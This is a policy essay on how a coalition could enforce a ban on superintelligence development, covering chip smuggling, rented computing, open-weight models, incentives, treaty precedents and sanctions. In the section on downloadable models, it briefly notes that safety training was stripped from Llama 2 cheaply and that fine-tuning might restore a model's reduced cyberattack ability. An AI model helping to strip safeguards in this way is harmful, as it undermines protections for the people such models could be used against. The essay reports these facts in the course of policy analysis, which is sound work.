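Trade statistics often show the first sign of leakage. In March 2025 Taiwan exported $1.87 billion of computer systems to Malaysia, up from about $400 million a year earlier and $3.4 million in March 2023, according to Tom's Hardware's *Massive 366 percent chip shipment surge to Malaysia*. Malaysia was also building real data centres, so the surge alone did not prove leakage. Comparing imports with electricity supply is a better test. A Bangkok company reportedly received about $2.5 billion of servers, which would need more than 100 megawatts. Grunewald notes that Thailand's data centres have only a few hundred megawatts in total.

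C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, found 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025. They were worth only $13.4 million in total. When one hub comes under scrutiny, smugglers can quickly move this kind of trade to a country with fewer inspectors.

The price of smuggled chips is one sign of how well the barrier works. Epoch AI reports that smuggled chips could sell in China for 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price. One dealer charged about $103 million for roughly $50 million of chips, while another added less than 30%. If the premium in a holdout fell while the country's demand stayed the same, more chips would probably be getting through. But the premium could also fall because demand had dropped, for example if the holdout had found a legal supplier or given up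 its project.

Open advertising is a less reliable sign. Researchers at the Center for a New American Security found 132 listings for controlled chips on three Chinese online marketplaces (CNAS 2025). The sellers' claims implied a stock of about 100,000 H100s, though the researchers thought the data were probably unreliable. Dealers in China can advertise because Chinese law does not forbid the trade. A holdout government buying for a secret project would have no reason to let anyone advertise, so the coalition would have to look for suspicious orders among those that chip sellers receive. In most of the smuggling cases that Grunewald describes, a little-known company ordered far more AI chips than its business could use and still received them.

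## Dealing with chips already abroad, rented computing and downloadable models

Controls on new chips do not affect the chips a holdout already has. They also do not stop it from renting computing power from data centres in member states or downloading models that others have trained.

### Chips in a state that refuses to join

The coalition could offer to buy the chips. In 1994 the United States bought about 600 kilograms of weapons-grade uranium that Kazakhstan had inherited from the Soviet Union and did not want. At the 2025 price of about $31,000 per H100, the 200,000 H100-equivalents that the first two Abu Dhabi buildings could hold would cost about $6 billion. Newer chips are cheaper for the same computing power, so the actual price would probably be lower. But a purchase requires a willing seller, and a government that expected an offer might stock up on chips to sell. To prevent this,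 the coalition could limit the offer to chips that had arrived before the announcement.

A holdout that wanted to keep its chips could let inspectors supervise them. The MIRI draft would need an exception for this, because its first article allows only parties to the agreement to have large clusters. Its rules for members would still be a useful model. They would require each government to register its chips, by serial number where possible, and to give 14 days' notice before moving any. A broken chip would count as working until inspectors certified its destruction, so that a government could not explain missing chips by claiming it had scrapped them.

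The large data-centre deals in the Gulf show what supervision a host country might accept. G42, an Emirati company, agreed to remove Chinese equipment before Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in it in 2024. When the US and the UAE announced the Abu Dhabi campus in May 2025, the UAE promised to align its security rules with American ones, prevent the diversion of chips, and pay for data centres in the United States at least as large as its own. That November the US Commerce Department let G42 and Saudi Arabia's Humain each buy up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips or their equivalent, provided they met security and reporting requirements. Most of the detailed requirements are not public.

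The published conditions aim to keep American technology away from China, and none limits the size of the models the host country may train. Enforcing them also depends on the promise of more chips. The UAE has a strong reason to comply while most of its campus is still empty, but if it refused to join a ban, the coalition would stop deliveries anyway, and Washington would then have much less to threaten it with. To keep some influence, the coalition would have to write inspection rights and training limits into the contracts now, before anyone knows which hosts will refuse.

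### How long the chips would last

The coalition could also withhold spare parts and software. After Iran's 1979 revolution, the United States cut off parts for the 79 F-14 fighters it had sold the country, but Iran kept some of them flying for decades by stripping others, smuggling parts and making its own. A data centre could likewise strip broken servers for parts. Cutting off software updates would make new models harder to run, but the programs already installed would keep working. Scher and colleagues point out that owners can decline to update a chip's built-in software, so the coalition couldn't rely on an update to disable chips it had already sold.

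The remaining option is to wait for the chips to wear out. The MIRI Technical Governance Team expects the stock outside the coalition to shrink gradually as chips break down and become obsolete. Some of the best evidence on breakdowns comes from Meta, which trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s. Over 54 days, 220 faults in the chips or their memory interrupted the run, equivalent to about 9% of the chips failing each year. The rate of permanent loss is probably lower, since technicians can fix some faults by restarting or repairing a machine.

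Even if it lost 9% of its chips a year, a cluster of 100,000 would take more than seven years to shrink by half, and the remaining 50,000 could still complete a run of 10^26 FLOP in 23 days. Better algorithms might also cancel out the loss. Algorithms formerly improved threefold a year. If research outside the ban continued at a tenth of that pace, the computing needed for a given result would fall by about 10% a year, so the holdout could do about as much each year with fewer chips.

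Obsolescence would help even less. Cloud companies usually write off servers over five or six years, and Microsoft retired its rentable V100 chips in 2025, eight years after Nvidia introduced them. Companies replace old chips largely because newer ones do the same work for less money and electricity, but a government with a secret project could accept the higher cost. The ban would also restrict the development of more efficient chips, so old ones would lose value more slowly. Waiting is therefore useful against a small stock, or alongside a purchase offer, but it would not be enough against a state with a large modern data centre.

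### Renting chips over the internet

A customer can rent chips in another country, upload data and software, and download the finished model. The coalition could respond in four ways, from mildest to most severe.

| Choice | What it would prevent | What could still get through |
|---|---|---|
| Monitored rental | Forbidden training runs on members' chips | Many small experiments |
| Identity checks on customers | Rental under a false name | Front companies with genuine papers |
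| Ban on rental to non-parties | Direct use of members' chips | Rental through intermediaries |
| Ban on access to AI models | Direct use of members' models | Use of downloaded models |

The MIRI draft relies on the first option. Because inspectors would already check how members' chips were being used, they should notice a non-party using them for forbidden training. But a customer renting 1,600 H100s could complete about a hundred training runs a week, each just below the 10^22 FLOP reporting threshold. Inspectors would have to add up each customer's runs, so they would need to know who the customers were.

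Identity checks would help with that, and American law has begun to require them. Under the January 2026 rule on selling H200 chips to China, the buyer must screen its own customers to prevent unauthorised remote access (Federal Register, 2026). These checks work poorly when a company in a third country rents the chips and lets someone else use them.

A complete ban on renting chips to a holdout would be simpler to enforce, but it would push the holdout towards buying or smuggling its own. The coalition can cut off rented chips within minutes, whereas it might need sabotage or force to stop chips inside the country. A ban would also hurt hospitals and ordinary companies that have nothing to do with ASI. For a state that is still undecided, monitored rental with identity checks seems better, though it gives the state less reason to join. A ban makes more sense once the state has started a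 forbidden project.

The most severe option is to stop non-parties from using members' AI models at all. A holdout could use a capable model to help with AI research, or train its own model on its answers, a technique called distillation. In February 2026 Anthropic alleged that three Chinese developers had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. Anthropic already barred Chinese customers, so some developers would probably evade a legal ban too.

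### What American law now covers

Until November 2026, American law did not regulate most of this business. The Commerce Department decided in 2009, and confirmed in 2014, that providing computing power over the internet was not an export, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Chinese company that could not legally buy an advanced chip could therefore rent one in Malaysia.

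Several Chinese companies have reportedly used, or arranged to use, AI chips in South-East Asia. The Wall Street Journal reported that four Chinese engineers flew to Malaysia in March 2025, each with 15 hard drives in a suitcase, to train a model on about 300 rented servers. The newspaper later found that INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up, had arranged to use about 2,300 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips in Indonesia. Those chips could complete a training run of 10^26 FLOP in under seven months. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that Alibaba and ByteDance were training their newest models in South-East Asia.

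A bill introduced in Congress in June 2026 would let cloud companies voluntarily report suspicious customers to the Commerce Department, according to the news agency IANS in *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026). The department acted before Congress did, with the rule it issued on 16 November. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party and co-sponsored the bill, said in the committee's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026) that China had been exploiting such loopholes "for years".

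Under the new rule, sellers need a licence to send advanced chips to a foreign data centre if they know it will provide significant computing power to companies from China or other countries under an American arms embargo. The rule applies according to where a company or its parent has its headquarters, so a Chinese firm cannot avoid it by renting through a subsidiary in Singapore. The rule also applies if a data centre takes on such customers after the chips arrive. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) exempts the recommendation systems that online shops and social media use. It adds that the United States may restrict imports from countries that tolerate evasion.

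The rule's threshold is high for a ban. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) puts it at 12 million units of "total processing performance", the American government's measure of chip power, or about 758 H100s. That many chips could perform 10^24 FLOP, the level prohibited by the MIRI draft, in about 15 days. The rule adds together data centres that share work over a network, but a customer might rent smaller amounts of computing from several unconnected companies and use them for separate experiments. Of the six possible holdouts discussed earlier, the embargo list includes Russia and North Korea but not India, France, the UAE or Saudi Arabia.

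### What a holdout can download

Open weights are a trained model's parameters, published so that anyone can download, run and modify them. The Chinese company Moonshot released its model Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026 and published the weights in November. Moonshot AI's download page, *Kimi-K3.1-Pro*, lists 2.8 trillion parameters. If each takes one byte, a holdout would need 35 H100s to hold the model in memory, which would cost about $1.1 million. The coalition could ask websites to remove the files, but it could not delete the copies people already had.

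Kimi K3.1 Pro was close to the frontier when it appeared. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) reports that the testing company Artificial Analysis gave it 55 points on its Intelligence Index, against 58 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and 53 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. By early December, newer closed models had moved 11 to 12 points ahead. *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (EconoTimes, 2026) also reports that, on a different index, Kimi matched a closed American model within 93 days. A holdout can therefore start only months behind the leaders without training anything itself. It would still need many more chips to run thousands of copies for research.

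A holdout could also try to undo a developer's precautions. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) describes how Moonshot reduced the model's ability to write working cyberattacks before publishing the weights. Further training might restore some of that ability. In 2023 researchers removed the safety training from Meta's Llama 2 for less than $200.

### Why further training has its own limit

Kimi K3.1 Pro also shows how much a developer can add to an existing model. It has the same base as Kimi K3, which Moonshot released in July, and differs mainly in its post-training, which used much more reinforcement learning. It scored 312 points higher than K3 on GDPval-AA, a test of realistic office work, according to *K3.1 Pro让了一只手，仍吊打GPT-6 Astra* (2026) by the Chinese outlet 字母榜. The test uses the Elo scale, on which a lead of that size means winning about 86% of comparisons.

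A ban that limited only new models would miss this kind of progress. Many downloadable models had already taken more than 10^24 FLOP to train. A developer that added another 10^24 to one of them might get a far more capable model than it could train from scratch under the same limit. The MIRI draft therefore allows only 10^23 FLOP of further training on models that existed before the ban. Scher and colleagues accept that nobody can stop people from using published weights, but think governments can prevent large modifications. The draft also counts any training of an older model as post-training, so that a developer cannot claim the higher limit by calling its work pre-training.

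The limit still allows ordinary adaptation. Kimi K3.1 Pro uses about 104 billion parameters to process each token, or fragment of text. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter per token, so 10^23 FLOP would be enough to train on about 160 billion tokens. A hospital or law firm could adapt the model to its own documents with far less. Large-scale reinforcement learning of the kind Moonshot used would probably exceed the limit.

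Enforcing the limit would be harder for smaller models, even in member states. The largest unmonitored cluster, sixteen H100s, could reach 10^23 FLOP in about ten weeks. Its 1,280 gigabytes of memory would be less than half of what Kimi K3.1 Pro needs at one byte per parameter, but enough for many smaller open models.

The limit would have no force in a holdout, because the state has not joined the treaty and inspectors could not enter to check. Other states could not withhold the model either, because the holdout already has a copy. With 1,000 H100s, it could pass 10^23 FLOP in 28 hours. Only a shortage of chips, data or skilled people would hold it back.

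Members would still have a good reason to obey the limit, because holdouts could download any improved models that members released openly. Most of the strongest open models come from China, the United States and France, and at least China and the United States would be in the core coalition. If Moonshot had to stop at K3.1 Pro, a holdout would have to make the next improvement itself.

### What gets worse with delay

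Delaying a ban would make the problem of open-weight models permanently worse. If open models stay about three months behind closed ones, a ban that began in December 2027 would leave every holdout with models roughly as capable as the best closed ones from September 2027. Installed chips would also become a bigger problem, since the Gulf states and India plan to add far more than they have now. But the coalition could still buy some of those chips or put them under inspection, and the rest would slowly wear out. Delay would hardly worsen the problem of rented computing, because coalition members could cut off access whenever they chose.

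Before they are ready to limit training, the United States and China could slow the spread of open weights by agreeing not to publish their strongest models. American policy has moved the other way. The November rule formally removed an export control on model weights that the Biden administration introduced in January 2025 and the government never enforced. That control applied only to unpublished weights, so enforcing it would not have stopped a holdout from getting Kimi K3.1 Pro.

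## Making membership worth more than staying out

Export controls can slow a forbidden project, but they give a government no reason to want the ban. A coalition would also need to make attractive offers, because each state that joins willingly is one fewer to watch. But holdouts would share the ban's main benefit, safety from ASI, without joining. A purely self-interested government will join when membership, even with its drawbacks, is worth more than free-riding on other countries' restraint.

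### A worked example

The figures in this example are invented. Joining the ban would cost a hypothetical country with an annual output of $500 billion, roughly that of the UAE, $4 billion a year: $1 billion for inspections and $3 billion in AI business it would have to give up. Its membership would make the ban slightly more effective, which is worth $1 billion a year to the country. It gets the rest of the ban's protection whether or not it joins, so that protection does not affect its choice.

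| Arrangement | Value of joining ($bn a year) | Value of staying out ($bn a year) | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| No inducement | −3 | 0 | Stay out |
| A benefit worth 5, open to everyone | +2 | +5 | Stay out |
| The same benefit, for members only | +2 | 0 | Join |
| Members-only benefit, plus an import ban that costs outsiders 2 | +2 | −2 | Join |
| The same, but the government values its chance of building ASI at 10 | +2 | +8 | Stay out |

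A benefit, however generous, gives a state a reason to join only if the coalition can withhold it from outsiders. That rules out open-weight models as a reward, since a holdout can download them anyway. The coalition could still reserve new chips, closed models and access to its markets for members. Its control over chips would matter more as a holdout's own chips wore out.

### What the proposals offer

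The MIRI Technical Governance Team suggests letting members use the coalition's computing clusters for socially beneficial AI. Richer members would give poorer ones technical help and help pay their costs, and the founders would do much of the monitoring early on, when it is most expensive.

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would let members buy AI chips and use them under supervision, but it would not oblige anyone to sell them chips or give them the right to use someone else's model without the owner's consent. It would give smaller states one clear financial advantage, because only members of the executive council would pay for the regular budget. At first, the United States and China would pay for all of it.

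The coalition could afford to give poorer countries useful amounts of computing. If it offered 100 of them the use of 1,000 H100s each, the chips would cost about $3.1 billion at the 2025 price, before electricity and staff, and would make up about 0.6% of the world's AI computing. Each country could run 28 copies of Kimi K3.1 Pro, each able to serve many users at once. A thousand H100s could also finish a prohibited training run in 12 days, so the coalition would probably want to keep the chips in monitored data centres and let the countries use them over the internet.

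Members would also get some say in decisions. Under the draft, the council could invite selected states to its discussions and show them sensitive information, but they would have no vote. All members could attend a review conference every three years. This might satisfy a small state that wanted to stay informed, but probably not India or France. Scher and colleagues also list security among the possible benefits, but don't specify who would protect whom. For the Gulf states, a firm promise of protection might matter more than any supply of chips.

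The MIRI team would pair these offers with a ban on importing AI services developed in non-party countries, partly to protect members' companies from cheaper foreign competitors. The import ban would also hurt the UAE, which hopes to export AI services, but it would not affect North Korea, which has no such business to lose.

### The Montreal Protocol

The strongest precedent for combining offers with trade rules is the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phased out chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) and other chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. Manufacturers used CFCs in refrigerators, aerosols and foam, and to clean electronics. *Article 4* of the treaty bans members from trading these chemicals with countries that have not joined.

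| Date | Trade rule, funding or membership |
|---|---|
| January 1989 | The treaty takes effect, with about 30 parties |
| January 1990 | Parties ban imports of the main CFCs and of halons, used in fire extinguishers, from non-parties |
| June 1990 | Parties agree to create a Multilateral Fund for developing countries |
| 1991–1993 | The fund receives $160 million, plus $80 million to cover India and China |
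| January 1993 | Parties ban exports of the same chemicals to non-parties |
| May 1993 | Deadline for banning imports of refrigerators and other listed products that contain them |
| 1994–1996 | The fund receives $510 million |
| September 1997 | The treaty has 163 parties, and $540 million is agreed for 1997–1999 |
| September 2009 | Every member of the United Nations is a party |

The trade rules had little effect on poorer countries at first. Apart from Mexico, very few developing countries joined before 1990, according to the OECD's *Experience with the Use of Trade Measures in the Montreal Protocol* (1997). India and China, with nearly 40% of the world's people, said they would join only if richer countries helped to pay. The fund covered the extra costs of compliance, and membership then rose quickly. Once India and China had joined, outsiders had few countries left to trade with, so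 almost all of them had reason to join too. The OECD concludes that money and trade rules worked together and that nobody can separate their effects.

South Korea's decision is the best evidence for the trade rules. It could probably have made all the CFCs it needed, and it expected giving them up to cost far more than the fund would pay. But it exported $13.5 billion of electronics in 1989, and the treaty allowed for a future ban on goods made with CFCs, even if they contained none. South Korea joined in 1992, apparently because of this threat, before anyone had established that such a ban was unenforceable. A year later, the treaty's experts reported that the cost of detecting the tiny traces of CFCs in goods would greatly outweigh the benefit, and that CFCs used to clean electronics left no trace. The parties then dropped the idea.

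A coalition against ASI would have the same trouble with goods made using a holdout's AI. Customs officers cannot tell whether a forbidden model helped to design a car or write an accounting program. The coalition could instead block payments to the holdout's AI companies and their contracts with members' firms, which is closer to banning the chemical itself.

CFCs were also much easier to give up. People wanted cold food and clean circuit boards, and industry found other ways to provide them, often more cheaply than it had predicted. Existing AI models could similarly meet the needs of a hospital or a software company, but they are no substitute for ASI to a government that wants military dominance.

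The Montreal Protocol also gave developing countries ten extra years to comply. Between 1986 and 1994, China's use of CFCs and halons nearly doubled and India's nearly tripled. The ozone layer could withstand that delay. A ban on ASI could cover new members' costs, but it could not allow them ten more years of unrestricted training.

The sums would have to be larger too. Nvidia's sales in the financial year that ended in January 2025 were about $130 billion, 13 times the CFC market of about $10 billion. *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* (Scher, 2025) instead compares the CFC market with Nvidia's $4 trillion value, which exaggerates the difference by setting a year's sales against the value of a whole company. The fund has also lasted far longer than the three years its first budget covered. IISD's *Ozone Cultivates Synergies to Tackle Environmental Challenges*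 reports that the fund's largest replenishment so far was just under $1 billion, and in July 2026 UNEP presented estimates of $1.2 billion to $1.7 billion for the next three years. A ban meant to last for decades would need donors willing to keep contributing for that long.

The ozone treaty lets parties trade with a non-party if they find that it fully complies with the rules and has supplied data to prove it. This clause would be especially useful to copy. The MIRI draft lets only parties own AI chips or the means of making them, so it would need a similar exception for Taiwan.

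### Chemicals and reactors

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since April 1997, also restricts trade with non-members. It sorts chemicals into three lists by the danger they pose. Members may not send chemicals on the first list, the most dangerous, to non-members. Since April 2000, members have also been barred from trading chemicals on the second list with non-members. These include thiodiglycol, which is used to make both inks and mustard gas. To export chemicals on the third list, which industry uses in large amounts, members need only a certificate from the buyer's government stating how the chemicals will be used.

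These rules helped bring in the United States. The American chemical industry warned that it could lose up to $600 million a year in exports if the country stayed out, and the Senate approved the treaty five days before it took effect. The convention now has 193 parties. Only Egypt, Israel, North Korea and South Sudan remain outside, and the first three have security reasons for staying out that outweigh lost chemical sales. Syria joined in 2013, after a sarin attack near Damascus, because the United States was threatening to bomb it. Trade rules seem to work better on countries whose exporters can put pressure on the government than on those where the army makes the decision.

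The NPT offers technology as well as market access. Article IV commits members to "the fullest possible exchange" of equipment and knowledge for peaceful nuclear energy. Scher describes this as compensation for states that gave up the bomb, and the MIRI draft applies the same idea by allowing supervised use of AI chips. The offer sometimes worked. South Korea ratified the NPT in 1975, when it wanted a Canadian reactor and Canada insisted on ratification.

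But for two decades non-members could get the benefit too. In 1975 West Germany agreed to sell up to eight reactors and the technology to enrich uranium to Brazil, which had not then joined the treaty. The main suppliers did not agree until 1992 to require inspection of all a buyer's nuclear plants, a condition that in practice favoured members.

Peaceful technology can also help a state build what the treaty forbids. The political scientist Matthew Fuhrmann found in 2009 that countries that received civilian nuclear help were more likely to start weapons programmes. This correlation is hard to interpret because a government that already wanted a bomb had reason to seek the help. The problem is worse with AI chips, which can switch from permitted to forbidden work at any time. If a new member kept asking for more chips while putting off inspections, the coalition would have reason to suspect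 that it had joined to get the hardware.

### How large a penalty must be

The economist William Nordhaus tried to calculate what it would take to stop free-riding on climate change. In *Climate Clubs* (2015), he proposed that a group of countries agree on a minimum price for carbon dioxide emissions and put the same tariff on all goods from non-members. He simulated the choices of 15 regions, with carbon prices from $12.50 to $100 a tonne and tariffs from zero to 10%.

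Without a tariff, the simulation produced no stable club that did more than its members would have done anyway. The penalty for staying out has to rise with what a club requires of its members. At the lower carbon prices, tariffs of a few per cent were enough to bring in most or all of the regions, but at $100 a tonne, even a 10% tariff did not achieve full participation.

Nordhaus chose a tariff on all goods because one based only on their carbon content would affect too little trade. A ban on AI services has the same weakness against a country that exports oil or wheat. If the country in the worked example sold $200 billion of goods a year to members, a general tariff of 5% could cost it up to $10 billion. At the full $10 billion, staying out would be worth −$2 billion instead of +$8 billion, and joining would be the better choice even for a government hoping for ASI.

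This assumes that members would keep the tariff in place and that the holdout would not retaliate. Nordhaus wanted governments to change trade law to permit the tariff and forbid retaliation. It also assumes that the government values its chance of ASI at only $10 billion a year, and nobody knows what figure a real government would use.

### When holding out pays

India's nuclear bargain with Washington shows how a holdout can eventually get the benefits of membership without joining. The bargain depended on the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members control most nuclear exports. For years the group had refused India reactors and uranium because India kept some of its plants closed to inspectors. In September 2008 the group's 45 members agreed to exempt India, although it was still outside the NPT.

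Refusal still hurt India, which waited 34 years after its first nuclear test for the waiver. By 2008, a uranium shortage had left its reactors running at around half capacity. But other governments could see that a large country with a promising market might be able to hold out until the rules changed. Pakistan asked for the same treatment and did not get it. China went ahead with two more reactors there, saying that an older agreement covered them.

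The suppliers' group decides by consensus, so any member could have blocked the exception. Several, including Austria, Ireland and New Zealand, objected but gave way after heavy American lobbying. Requiring consensus is therefore weak protection when the most powerful member wants an exception. In a ban on ASI, the first sign of trouble might be a large holdout requesting special terms, with support from a core member whose companies want the holdout's business.

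One remedy would be to promise early members any better terms that the coalition later gave to a latecomer. The coalition would then have to extend any exception for one state to all early members, which would make its refusals easier to believe. The drawback is that the coalition might sometimes have good reason to offer more to a state with many chips, as the Montreal Protocol's members did with India and China.

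### Promises a state may not believe

A government also has to believe it will receive what the coalition offers. Ukraine inherited about 1,900 long-range nuclear warheads from the Soviet Union and had sent them all to Russia by 1996. In return it received reactor fuel, financial help and the Budapest Memorandum of December 1994, in which Russia, the United States and Britain promised to respect its borders. Russia seized Crimea in 2014 and invaded the rest of the country in 2022.

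Ukraine had less bargaining power than this account suggests, because Moscow held the launch codes. The memorandum also did not oblige the United States or Britain to fight for it. But the case is discouraging for a ban led by the United States and China, because Russia broke a promise it had made itself. Vietnam, which has its own territorial dispute with China, would hardly feel safer because of a Chinese promise. An American promise to defend Vietnam against China might satisfy it, but would strain the partnership the ban depended on.

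Libya's leader, Muammar Gaddafi, agreed in December 2003 to give up his chemical and nuclear weapons programmes. The United States lifted most of its sanctions in 2004 and restored full diplomatic relations two years later. In 2011, during a civil war, NATO aircraft attacked Gaddafi's forces, and rebels killed him that October. The Western governments had delivered the economic benefits and never promised to keep him in power. North Korea nevertheless called the 2003 bargain a trick to disarm Libya. Leaders who fear for their survival are likely to read the episode the same way, and trade benefits would not reassure them.

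An offer of AI access could also prove unreliable. Forethought asks what Britain could realistically do if the United States cut it off from frontier AI, and suggests that allies demand switches that would let them disable American data centres if they were cut off. Washington would be very reluctant to agree. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) argues that middle powers need enough capacity and choice of their own to keep dependence from turning into subordination. Access to computing only through American or Chinese data centres would not give them that.

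Chips on a country's own soil are a more believable benefit because nobody can take them away remotely, but they are also more useful for a breakout. The coalition could ease this tradeoff by putting shared clusters in several member countries and requiring more than one government to agree before anyone lost access. It could also deliver benefits early. The Montreal Protocol's fund gave developing countries half the seats on its executive committee, so recipients did not depend on the donors' goodwill. The MIRI draft gives recipients no comparable share of power.

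### Which states limited AI could win over

The value of an attempt at ASI depends on a government's chance of success. Suppose a government values success at ten years of national output, and the coalition's benefits are worth 1% of output a year. If the government thinks it has a 0.1% chance, the attempt is worth 1% of one year's output, the same as one year of benefits. At a 2% chance, the attempt is worth 20 years of benefits, and at 20%, it is worth 200 years. These figures are invented and leave out the cost of trying, but they suggest that the coalition's benefits could be worth more than an attempt at ASI to countries with few chips, but not to those near the frontier.

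Fear of ASI can deter even a capable state. If the same government counted a catastrophe as the loss of a hundred years' output, the attempt would stop being worthwhile once it put the chance of its own ASI causing one above about 9%. Scher and colleagues report that many experts' estimates of the danger are already about that high. Evidence that raised a government's estimate from 5% to 15% could therefore do more to dissuade it than any plausible gift of chips.

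Most governments have no realistic path to ASI, so access to existing AI should be attractive to them. Forethought argues that much of the income from AI may go to whoever owns the factories, expertise and customer relationships that make it useful. If so, a country could gain a great deal without building the best model. But this argument is about access to frontier AI that keeps improving, and under a ban that improvement would largely have stopped.

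The UAE and Saudi Arabia would probably accept limited AI if their data centres could keep earning money and they trusted the promise of protection. India would also want a larger role in decisions. It has a lot to lose from trade rules because it exports about $200 billion of software and IT services a year. Its customers would struggle to tell which of those services relied on forbidden AI, so India could end up in a similar position to South Korea with its electronics.

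France would be harder to persuade, because access to the best existing American and Chinese models would help its companies but would not replace the independence that Mistral is supposed to provide. A seat on the council and some of the shared clusters might come closer. Russia and North Korea would care much less about AI services than about military security and the survival of their governments. North Korea would probably ask for food, fuel and an end to existing sanctions before chips.

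## Sanctioning a state that refuses

If its offers failed, the coalition could impose economic sanctions, which are limits that states put on their dealings with another state to change its behaviour. Scher and colleagues reserve them for governments that inducements do not win over. An earlier version of their treaty, *Article XII* on the If Anyone Builds It website, would have members try trade restrictions, asset restrictions and visa bans before sabotage or force, except in emergencies.

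### From visa bans to a full embargo

| Instrument | What it does | Likely effect on an ASI project |
|---|---|---|
| Visa bans | Keep named officials and executives out of member states | Very small |
| Asset freezes | Lock money and property that the target holds abroad | Small for individuals, large for a central bank's reserves |
| Sectoral bans | Stop trade with one industry, or loans to it | Depends on whether the industry pays for the project or equips it |
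| Exclusion from payment systems | Cuts banks off from dollar payments or from SWIFT, the network that carries banks' transfer instructions | Makes every foreign purchase slower and dearer |
| Secondary sanctions | Penalise firms elsewhere that deal with the target | Close many of the ways round the other measures |
| Full embargo | Ends nearly all trade and finance | Severe, but ordinary people suffer most |

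Secondary sanctions can reach firms that have broken no law in their own country. The US Treasury told European and Asian companies to choose between doing business in American financial markets and in Iran. Many left Iran, as Eric Lorber recounts in a reply to Gary Hufbauer's essay *Sanctions Sometimes Succeed*. The French bank BNP Paribas paid $8.9 billion in penalties for processing payments for countries under American sanctions. According to *Economic Sanctions* (Felbermayr, Morgan and colleagues, 2024), American pressure on third countries has cost Cuba more than direct American sanctions have.

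Governments have almost stopped using full embargoes. In the early 1990s, they covered about 3% of all pairs of countries, but since 2003 they have covered less than 0.1%. One reason is the embargo on Iraq, which became notorious for its effect on children. Later research found that Iraq's government had rigged the best-known survey of child deaths, but few governments wanted to impose a similar embargo again.

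### The middle-power ladder

Under the middle-power proposal, a state doing dangerous AI research outside the agreed inspections would first face stricter export controls. As its work grew more dangerous, members would move to targeted sanctions, then broad embargoes and finally complete economic isolation. A named AI activity would trigger each step. If the proposal used the limits in the MIRI draft, for example, an unregistered cluster might trigger export controls, and a training run above 10^24 FLOP might trigger sanctions on the companies and officials responsible.

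All members would apply each step together to spread any retaliation, and the triggers would be published beforehand so that outsiders know what to avoid. *Success of Economic Sanctions Threats*, a statistical study, supports this advance warning. It found that threats work much better when they would cost the target more. Threats also do better relative to imposed sanctions when there is less uncertainty and when the government making the threat would suffer politically at home for backing down.

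A published ladder also has drawbacks. A holdout could stop just below each trigger, for instance with a run of 9×10^23 FLOP, and still learn a good deal. Hufbauer objects to gradual pressure because it gives the target time to adapt and to rally its people against foreigners. He advises governments to impose sanctions at full strength from the start. A published ladder is compatible with that advice if it has only a few steps, all of them severe, and lets members skip some when a project is moving fast.

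### How often sanctions work

*Economic Sanctions Reconsidered* (third edition, 2007), by Hufbauer, Schott, Elliott and Oegg, contains the best-known dataset on sanctions. It scores each episode from one to four on how much the sanctioning government achieved, and again on how much the sanctions contributed. An episode is a success if the product of the two scores is nine or more. With updates to 2014, about a third of 224 episodes since 1914 counted as successes.

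The political scientist Robert Pape thought this standard far too generous. The Wilson Quarterly's *The Sanctions Dud* summarises his recount of an earlier edition, which counted 40 successes in 115 cases, of which Pape accepted five. He found that direct or indirect force had settled 18 of the others, that the target never made the demanded concession in eight, and that six were trade disputes. Kimberly Elliott defended the original count, and Pape answered her in *Why Economic Sanctions Still Do Not Work*.

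The two counts differ mainly in whether they require sanctions to succeed alone. Pape's count is the better guide for a coalition that wants to avoid force altogether, but the higher figure is more relevant if the coalition keeps force in reserve, as the MIRI draft intends.

*Threat and Imposition of Economic Sanctions 1945-2005* (Morgan, Bapat and Kobayashi, 2014) presents a third dataset, which covers threats as well as sanctions. Of its 1,412 cases, 567 never went beyond a threat. The dataset records how 1,024 of the 1,412 cases ended.

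| Count | What counts as success | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Hufbauer and colleagues, 224 episodes | The sender achieved part of its aim and sanctions contributed substantially | 34% |
| Pape, 115 cases | The target conceded because of sanctions rather than force | 4% |
| Morgan and colleagues, 1,024 cases | The target gave in, partly or fully | 37.5% |
| The same 1,024 cases | The target gave in or negotiated a settlement | 56% |

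These averages probably overstate how well sanctions would work against an ASI project. Nearly half of the cases that Morgan and colleagues collected were trade disputes, where the stakes are usually much lower. For ambitious goals since 1970, such as weakening an opponent's military, Hufbauer's tables list 15 successes in 53 episodes, or 28%. The success rate was 46% where the two sides had been on cordial terms but 18% where they had been adversaries, and 47% against democracies but 27% against autocracies. By these figures, sanctions would be more likely to work against France or India than against Russia or North Korea.

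The evidence on large coalitions is mixed. Morgan and colleagues found that 51% of multilateral sanctions succeeded, compared with 31% of unilateral ones. The gap may partly exist because governments unite more easily against some targets than others. Hufbauer warns that governments often weaken sanctions to reach agreement. Agreeing on a ladder of sanctions in advance would reduce that problem, provided members kept to it when the target was a friendly state.

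### Why successes are hard to see

A government that expects to give in under sanctions has good reason to give in before they start. Governments that still refuse have mostly decided they can withstand the sanctions. Studies of imposed sanctions therefore mostly cover the hardest cases, a selection effect.

Suppose 100 governments want a forbidden programme. Eighty depend heavily on foreign trade and drop the idea when threatened with sanctions. The other twenty go ahead, and sanctions later stop four of them. The success rate of imposed sanctions would be 20%, although the policy as a whole stopped 84 of the 100 programmes.

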